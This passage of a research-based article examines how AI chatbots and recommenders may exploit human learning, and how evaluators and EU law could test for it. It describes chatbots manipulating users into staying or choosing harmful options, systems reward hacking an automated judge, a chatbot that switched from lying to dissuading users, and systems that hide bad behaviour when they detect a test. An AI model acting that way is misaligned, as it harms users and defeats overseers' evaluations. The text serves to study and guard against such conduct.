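Some of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave politely. Among those who answered a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were going and 43% were courteous. One person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. The researchers had told everyone when to say goodbye, so some people may not have wanted to leave yet.

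When 1,137 other people read these exchanges, the replies that induced guilt or described physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Training a system to increase time spent while avoiding complaints might therefore favor the hint, which also held people longest.

These experiments show that a single sentence can delay people's departure, but they provide less evidence about learning. The hint leads people to expect something worth hearing, so it most closely resembles overvaluation in planning. Politeness is a social norm rather than a failure of learning. De Freitas and colleagues also tested only one goodbye per person. Under the value update, people should lose interest in a hint that never leads to anything, but a hint that sometimes leads to a good story could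 keep working for a long time. Nobody has tested either prediction over weeks of use.

### Loneliness and confiding in a chatbot

In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study of 1,131 Character.AI users, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues examined longer relationships with chatbots. People who used the chatbots intensively tended to report higher well-being overall, according to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026). But among those with few friends or relatives to confide in, intensive use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to tell the chatbots sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

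The results are correlations, although the article describes the chatbots as making some people feel worse. The sensitive topics included emotional distress and suicidal thoughts, so people who already felt worse had more to disclose.

If the chatbots did deepen loneliness, they would come close to reproducing the cycle of addiction, in which withdrawal creates a need that the drug then relieves. That cycle seemed hardly possible without a drug. But a companion that eased a user's loneliness for an evening and led her to see less of her friends could also create the need that brings her back. Zhang compares such a companion to a "social snack". The Character.AI study can't show this cycle because it didn't follow people over time.

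Another study did so, with mixed results, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using them seemed to make people lonelier over time. But in one analysis, greater chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later. The researchers urged caution because the analyses were exploratory. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. Chatbots could both relieve loneliness and worsen it if the relief is brief and the harm slow, or if people respond differently.

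### Attachment, addiction or neither

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo argues that the many studies describing these relationships as attachment or addiction haven't shown either. The team examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 had measured. Dolan (2026) reports on the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

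The 12 reviewed studies did not show that people form true attachments to social AI, in the psychological sense, or develop a distinct behavioral addiction to it. An attached person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, relies on it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction requires losing control over a behavior, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that people's involvement with social AI varies widely and doesn't follow a single path from affection to disorder.

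This is a serious objection to much of the public discussion, because researchers who count frequent use or warm feelings as symptoms will find addiction wherever a product is popular. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may be using it as other people use a diary. In one of the reviewed studies, of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness, but 90% also felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot.

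Research on older technologies gives the sceptics some support. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* (Solly, Albertella and colleagues, 2025) notes that the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual names only gambling and gaming as addictive behaviors, while problematic social networking remains a candidate. It found strong evidence linking gambling disorder to inflexible thinking, but less evidence linking other behaviors to compulsivity. It also found very few studies that followed people as a problem developed.

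But the review can't show that AI companions are harmless. It relies on a reconstructed set of studies, which it describes as incomplete, because the original search records were lost. Some of the studies also concerned robots or scripted chatbots, which may have little in common with current companions. Weak evidence for addiction also doesn't rule out exploitation. An app can work against a person's decision to leave without causing a disorder, as when a chatbot hints at a secret and she stays for another minute and a half.

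### Why these studies are hard to interpret

Most of the worrying results come from comparing heavy users with light ones, but the two groups can differ even if a product harms nobody. Suppose an app has no effect on loneliness, and 200 of its 1,000 users were lonely before they joined. If 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, a survey would find that 43% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 16% of light users.

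People's accounts of their own use can also be wrong. Fewer than 12% of the Character.AI users gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half called a chatbot a friend, companion or romantic partner. In the full chat records that 244 of them shared, more than 80% of conversations centered on emotional or social support. Those records are better evidence of what people did, although people with embarrassing conversations may not have shared theirs.

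Researchers outside the companies have worked around their lack of access. Milli and Epstein and their colleagues used browser extensions, Zhang and Zhao asked people to donate their chats, and De Freitas and colleagues wrote to the apps while posing as users. These methods reveal what a product shows people, but not what it was trained to increase or which alternatives the company tried and rejected. The ChatGPT studies had much better data because OpenAI employees helped write them, but this also means the company helped judge its own product.

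Companies already run the kind of experiment that would answer many of these questions. Twitter randomly gave some users a chronological feed and learned that its ranking kept people on the site longer. Months later, it could have asked both groups whether they were glad they had spent that time there. Outside researchers making the same comparison have to persuade people to change their own feeds, and those who agree may already be unhappy with their feeds.

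## How to test an AI system for exploiting human learning

In most tests of manipulation, evaluators either score a system's replies or compare people's opinions before and after a single conversation. These tests can catch a chatbot that lies or flatters, but they may miss a system that exploits how people learn, because it may take weeks to have an effect.

### Scoring what a model writes

*DarkBench* (2025) is a set of 660 prompts meant to draw out "dark patterns", a designer's term for features that work against the user, such as flattery or tricks to keep them talking. Its developers wrote some prompts by hand and had language models write more. They ran the prompts on 14 models and used other language models to judge the replies. A test like this is easy enough to repeat on every new version of a model, but it doesn't measure how the model's replies affect people.

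*CogManip* (2026) covers conversations of several turns in which a language model plays the user, so the test doesn't expose real people to manipulation. But a simulated user that starts afresh in each conversation can't form a habit, and one conversation can't make it come back the next day.

### One conversation with real people

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people. Each person faced three invented situations, either about money (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotions (such as coping with criticism at work). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker whose subscription would eventually break the budget. People rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some people talked to a chatbot that tried to help. Others talked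 to one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some of these chatbots also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

In the situations about money, people moved to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the hidden-aim chatbot that had no list of tactics, and 28.3% of the time with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list barely changed these rates. About 87% of the people who talked to the hidden-aim chatbot without the list found it helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

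*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest trial of this kind, with nine studies and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. People discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push one side. It was also told to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and not to invent facts or deceive in another. A control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the chatbot. Afterwards, people could put part of a bonus payment behind their choice, for example by donating it to a campaign, so the studies measured actions as well as opinions.

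Counting a system's manipulative replies is a poor way to measure how much it influences people. In the policy studies, the model used at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not, but the two conditions often had the same effect on people. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, and speaking ill of outsiders with more, though the researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics also added little. In the simulations reported in *Position*, more frequent attacks on a user's trust were not always more effective, because their timing mattered.

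The effects in Akbulut and colleagues' trial are hard to interpret because the control group received six cards instead of talking to a chatbot. A conversation may teach or interest people more than the cards do, even without manipulation. In the health studies, the cards were unusually persuasive, and the chatbot told not to deceive strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. A better control would be a chatbot that presents the same arguments and openly states which side it supports.

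The trial also gives reason to doubt that tests with simulated users show how a model treats real people. In extra conversations where a language model played the participant, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people.

Google DeepMind uses a smaller trial of this type when it decides whether a new model needs extra protection. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in which Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not influence people significantly more. Its results were not close to the level that would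 trigger an alert.

This threshold addresses misuse, where someone uses a model to manipulate people on a large scale. It would not obviously apply to an app that learned in training to keep each user up twenty minutes too late.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's guidelines, four conditions must all hold under its first paragraph, point (a):

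1. A company has placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

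There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behavior and the harm. A randomized trial is a good way to test the third condition, because its control group shows what people would have decided without the technique.

The word "purposefully" does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" its training on human feedback, the process behind much of the evidence on chatbots. But the guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company whose recommender had learned to exploit hidden rewards would probably argue that the manipulation was incidental.

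Significant harm may be the hardest condition to show. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the factors in the guidelines, which include cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. A trial that ends after one conversation can't measure any of these.

Point (b) of the same paragraph prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Being easy to steer with well-timed rewards doesn't put a person in these categories, although point (a) could still protect her. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. Authorities have to assess each case individually.

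### Why one session is not enough

A first session can be misleading as well as incomplete, as with the trustee that repaid people generously at first. A feed that starts with frequent rewards and gives fewer later would also look best on the first day.

*Position* argues that evaluators should test whole sequences of interactions, because people decide how much to rely on an AI based on their last few experiences with it. Its search of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI systems found only nine that dealt seriously with the human user.

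Different weaknesses also leave different traces, so one test can't cover them all:

| Weakness | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Hidden rewards, early impressions, attraction to patterns | A preference between equally good options |
| Slow extinction and the return of old behavior | Use that persists or comes back after a break |
| Habit | Use that continues after it has served its purpose |
| Weak planning, cue-driven responses, discounting | Use that people later regret |
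| Learning more from confirmation | Growing certainty from balanced evidence |

### Options with equal rewards

An evaluator can turn the two-square game into a test by making two options equally good and letting the system decide only the order, timing or wording of what people see. For a recommender, the options could be two collections of videos that other viewers have rated equally. The evaluator picks the target option at random for each person, so individual tastes cancel out. A control group gets the same rewards in random order.

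The evaluator measures how much more often people choose the target with the system than in the control group. She needs the control group because some people will settle on one option after a lucky start, whatever the system does. Luck favors both options equally often, so it can't explain a consistent difference between the groups. A week later, she offers everyone the same choice without the system to see whether the preference has lasted.

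In a test of a chatbot, facts can take the place of rewards. After a user makes a decision, the chatbot must present four facts that support it and four that count against it. If users become surer of their decision than people who read the same eight facts in random order, the chatbot's ordering and wording caused the difference.

This test misleads mainly because it is a game. A system that can steer people between squares for pennies might never do anything similar in use, and one that fails might exploit a weakness that the game leaves out. The results also depend on the system's goal. If the evaluator rewards it each time someone chooses the target, she learns what it can do. To learn what it tends to do, she should reward it for return visits or ratings, as the company does, and check whether these rise without the options improving.

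### Weeks of use, followed by a break

A test for dependence has to run for weeks and continue after people stop using the product. The evaluator could randomly assign people to an optimized app, the same app without the optimization, or no app. Comparing the two versions shows what the optimization adds, which a comparison with no app can't do.

After, say, six weeks, everyone takes a two-week break. Then the evaluator sends each former user one plain message saying the app is available again, and counts how many return. The evaluator also measures people's sleep, mood and time with friends throughout. People also return to things they like, so a higher return rate with the optimized app is most worrying among those who had said they wanted to use it less.

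People who drop out are the main source of error. Suppose the optimized app makes 50 of its 500 users miserable. If 60% of the miserable users and 20% of the others quit the trial, 20 miserable users remain among 380. The measured rate of misery would then be 5.3%, about half the true rate of 10%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to keep contacting the people who quit and count them in the group they started in.

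Distress during the break is also ambiguous. It could be a sign of dependence, or people could simply miss something useful.

### Use that outlasts its purpose

An evaluator can adapt outcome devaluation to products by meeting a user's need another way and checking whether she keeps coming back. Suppose the commuter opens her news app to find out what happened overnight. On randomly chosen mornings, the evaluator emails her the same stories before she leaves home. If she opens the app on 80% of ordinary mornings but only 20% of email mornings, she was mostly coming for the news. If she still opens it on 70% of email mornings, something other than the news is bringing her back.

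Testers measure how far visits fall on the email mornings in people using the optimized app and in a control group using a version without the optimization. If visits fall less with the optimized version after the same amount of use, the optimization has probably made people less sensitive to what they get from the app.

The evaluator can mistake a visit made for another purpose for a habit, an error that may have affected some laboratory tests. The commuter may visit because she also enjoys the crossword, or because she hasn't read the email. The evaluator should therefore ask users what they came for and whether they had already read the stories, but only after the visit. Asking beforehand might make people stop and think, which could suppress the habit being measured.

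### What people endorse later

An evaluator can measure regretted use by picking sessions at random and asking users the next day whether they are glad they spent that time. The control group again uses the unoptimized version. Suppose optimization raises viewing from 60 to 80 minutes a day, and the share people regret rises from 10% to 25%. Regretted time then rises from 6 to 20 minutes a day, which accounts for 14 of the 20 extra minutes.

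The answers can mislead if the system has changed what people want. The evaluator can detect such a change by asking everyone how much they want to use the app, both before the trial and at the end. Suppose both groups wanted an hour a day at first. If the control group still wants an hour and users of the optimized version now want two, the optimization has probably changed what those users want. The trial can't show whether this is bad for them, because people also come to want more of things that are good for them.

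### Simulated learners

Evaluators can test a system for exploitation before exposing anyone to it by using learner models fitted to human choices. They let the system interact with a learner model and measure how far the learner model's choices shift, compared with the same model under a random schedule. A simulation can cover months of use in a short time and include as many rare types of user as the evaluators want.

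A simulated learner may differ from people in ways that affect the test, as Q-learning did in the two-square game. Language models are not a safe substitute for fitted models either. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models with 110 people on tasks of 100 choices and found that the models showed human biases but learned differently. A language model can therefore share a person's biases and still respond differently to a reward schedule.

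Fitting several different learner models reduces this risk, since a schedule that steers all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. A schedule's failure to steer any of them is only weak evidence that it is safe, because a model fitted to half-hour games, for example, doesn't capture habits that take two months to form.

### Drift in a company's logs

Logs cover months of real use, including by people who would never join a trial. An auditor can use them to check whether the system treats a user differently than when she started using it, for example whether good stories now come less often or more prompts arrive late at night. The auditor measures how quickly the treatment changes, alongside changes in the user's own behavior. The best control is a "holdout", a small random group of users whom the company keeps on an unoptimized version for months.

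Without a holdout, average use can change even if no individual's behavior does. Suppose 500 people open an app 5 times a day and another 500 open it 15 times, for an average of 10. A year later, 80% of the light users and 20% of the heavy users have left. The remaining 100 light users and 400 heavy users each open it as often as before, but the average is now 13. Tracking the same individuals solves this problem, but an election or a cold winter could still change everyone's use at once.

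Auditors can also send a system the same request with different user histories and compare the replies. This would have exposed the chatbot that learned to encourage harmful urges in users who liked red, but only if the auditor had varied the users' favorite color. To decide what to vary, auditors can check logs for users who get unusual replies.

### How many people a trial needs

In a trial with two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

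n = 15.7 × (SD / shift)²

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, and the shift is the average difference the trial should be able to detect. The factor of 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a shift of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift.

A realistic value for SD is about 17 percentage points, based on RaCaS, which raised choices of the target by 19.8 points, an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. With that SD, a trial needs about 183 people per group to detect an average shift of 5 points. This is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues had about 370 per group in their nine studies.

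In the therapy chatbot experiment, the smallest share of susceptible users was 2%, which would be two million people in a product with 100 million users. If a system affects only 2% of its users and shifts their choices by 20 points, the average moves by 0.4 points, and the trial needs about 28,600 people per group. With 183 per group, only three or four of the people using the system would be affected, and the trial would detect the effect about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

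Looking for extreme users instead of comparing averages doesn't help much by itself. If the rates at which people choose the target follow a bell curve around 50%, about 2.3% of an unaffected group would choose it more than 84% of the time. Including the affected users raises this to 2.6%, and detecting that difference also takes about 28,000 people per group.

There are better ways to find the affected 2%:

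| Trial | People per group |
|---|---|
| Compare averages, measured once | 28,600 |
| Also adjust for an earlier measurement of each person (correlation 0.7) | 14,600 |
| Recruit a group in which 3% are susceptible | 12,700 |
| Recruit a group in which 20% are susceptible | 286 |
| Count people who move more than 15 points from their own baseline | About 550 |

Recruiting susceptible people is very effective if the evaluator can find them, because making them ten times as common in the sample cuts the number of participants needed a hundredfold. But selecting people with a weak predictor, such as a score for planning, might do no better than the third row. Recruiting people who have already asked for help with gambling or heavy phone use would probably work better. The method in *Attractor Inversion* might identify others, if its results hold up. Results from a high-risk group don't show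 how common the harm is among users in general.

The last row assumes that an unaffected person's score changes between the two measurements with a standard deviation of only 5 points, which requires measuring each person precisely. Even with 200 choices before and 200 after, chance alone would produce that much variation in someone whose preference stayed the same. A single short game therefore can't supply enough data, but an app that people open many times a day could supply it within weeks. The control group is still necessary because some people's behavior changes a great deal for reasons unrelated to the system.

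Longer trials can also be more sensitive. If a system shifts choices by half a point per session, a one-session trial needs about 18,300 people per group. If the effect adds up to 10 points over 20 sessions, 46 per group would be enough. A small trial lasting a month could therefore reveal more than a huge one lasting an afternoon, though an evaluator can't count on this because real effects may fade or level off.

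Searching the results for affected subgroups can produce false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated subgroups has a 64% chance of at least one. She can guard against this by looking for subgroups in half of the data and testing them in the other half. Before recruiting anyone, she can also create artificial data in which 2% of users are affected and check whether her analysis finds them.

### Systems that recognize a test

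The European Commission's guidelines describe a system that learns to detect when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behavior and resumes it afterwards. They treat this as a deceptive technique that may be prohibited if it is likely to cause significant harm. A simple recommender can't do this deliberately, but a capable chatbot might notice that the products under discussion don't exist or that the user seems to be following a script. In late 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges testing whether it could work out and use facts about its own situation.

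Evaluators can check whether a system behaves differently when tested by comparing its behavior in the test with its behavior in ordinary use. If a companion app pressures one in a hundred departing users during a trial, but its logs show one in ten in ordinary use, the trial can't be trusted. A long-running holdout largely avoids this problem because the system deals with real users who have their own reasons for using it.

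### Consent and harm to participants

An evaluator who suspects that a system harms people can't just expose volunteers to it and wait to see whether they are harmed. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, used imaginary decisions and debriefed participants afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investments, supplements and campaign groups so that nobody could lose savings or take something harmful. These precautions were reasonable, but they excluded the people and stakes that matter most for rare, serious harm.

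An evaluator can remove the suspected exploitation instead of adding it. The evaluator recruits people who already use the product and randomly gives half of them a version without the late-night prompts or the optimized ranking. Nobody faces more risk than before, so people with existing problems can take part. If those with the plainer version sleep better and regret less, the removed features were probably doing harm. This design can miss damage that lasts after the features are removed, and it can't be used before a product is released.

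Consent is also difficult, because people who know exactly what a trial is testing for may behave differently. Participants can agree in advance that researchers will withhold some details until the end, with the right to withdraw their data once they learn those details. The trial also needs a rule for stopping early, based on the worst-affected participants as well as the average, because a few people could get much worse while the average looked fine.

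### Access to company data

Several of these designs need information that only the company has. An auditor has to know which score the system was trained to raise, which version each user received and when, and what happened to users who left. For holdouts, the company also has to run the unoptimized version, ideally with someone outside the company choosing at random which users get it.

The EU AI Act allows regulators to request documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and to evaluate those models. A recommender built for one app may not count as a general-purpose model, so regulators would need to get access to it through other parts of the law. Privacy is also an obstacle, because the most useful logs contain people's most personal conversations. As a compromise, the auditor could write the analysis, run it on the company's computers, and take away only the totals. The company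 could still leave out unfavorable records, so the auditor would need to check the totals against another source, such as histories that users donate.

### When a test becomes a training target

A company whose system fails one of these tests may start training it to pass. This could remove the exploitation, or replace it with a form that the test doesn't measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to study this. The paper adds a bonus to an automated judge's score whenever an answer has a particular feature that a biased judge would favor. Researchers can then look for the point in training when the system starts using that feature to raise its score.

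If α is 0.2, a worse answer worth 0.7 with the feature scores 0.9 and beats an honest answer worth 0.8 without it. A detector of manipulative replies also misses some manipulation, which then has the same kind of advantage. When researchers filtered out a booking chatbot's lies, the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

The other measures can fail in similar ways. An app trained to reduce next-day regret could learn to ask about sessions when people are in a good mood. One trained to pass the email test could learn to hide its usual tricks on mornings when the user has already read the news.

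Evaluators can keep some tests secret and never use their scores in training. Secrecy protects a test only partly, because a company that develops ten versions and releases whichever scores best on the secret test is still selecting for whatever the test rewards, including its errors. Evaluators would weaken that selection by telling the company only whether a version passed and by using new tasks and new people each time. They can also rely more on outcomes outside the system's control, such as sleep or bank balances, which are harder to fake than a rating.
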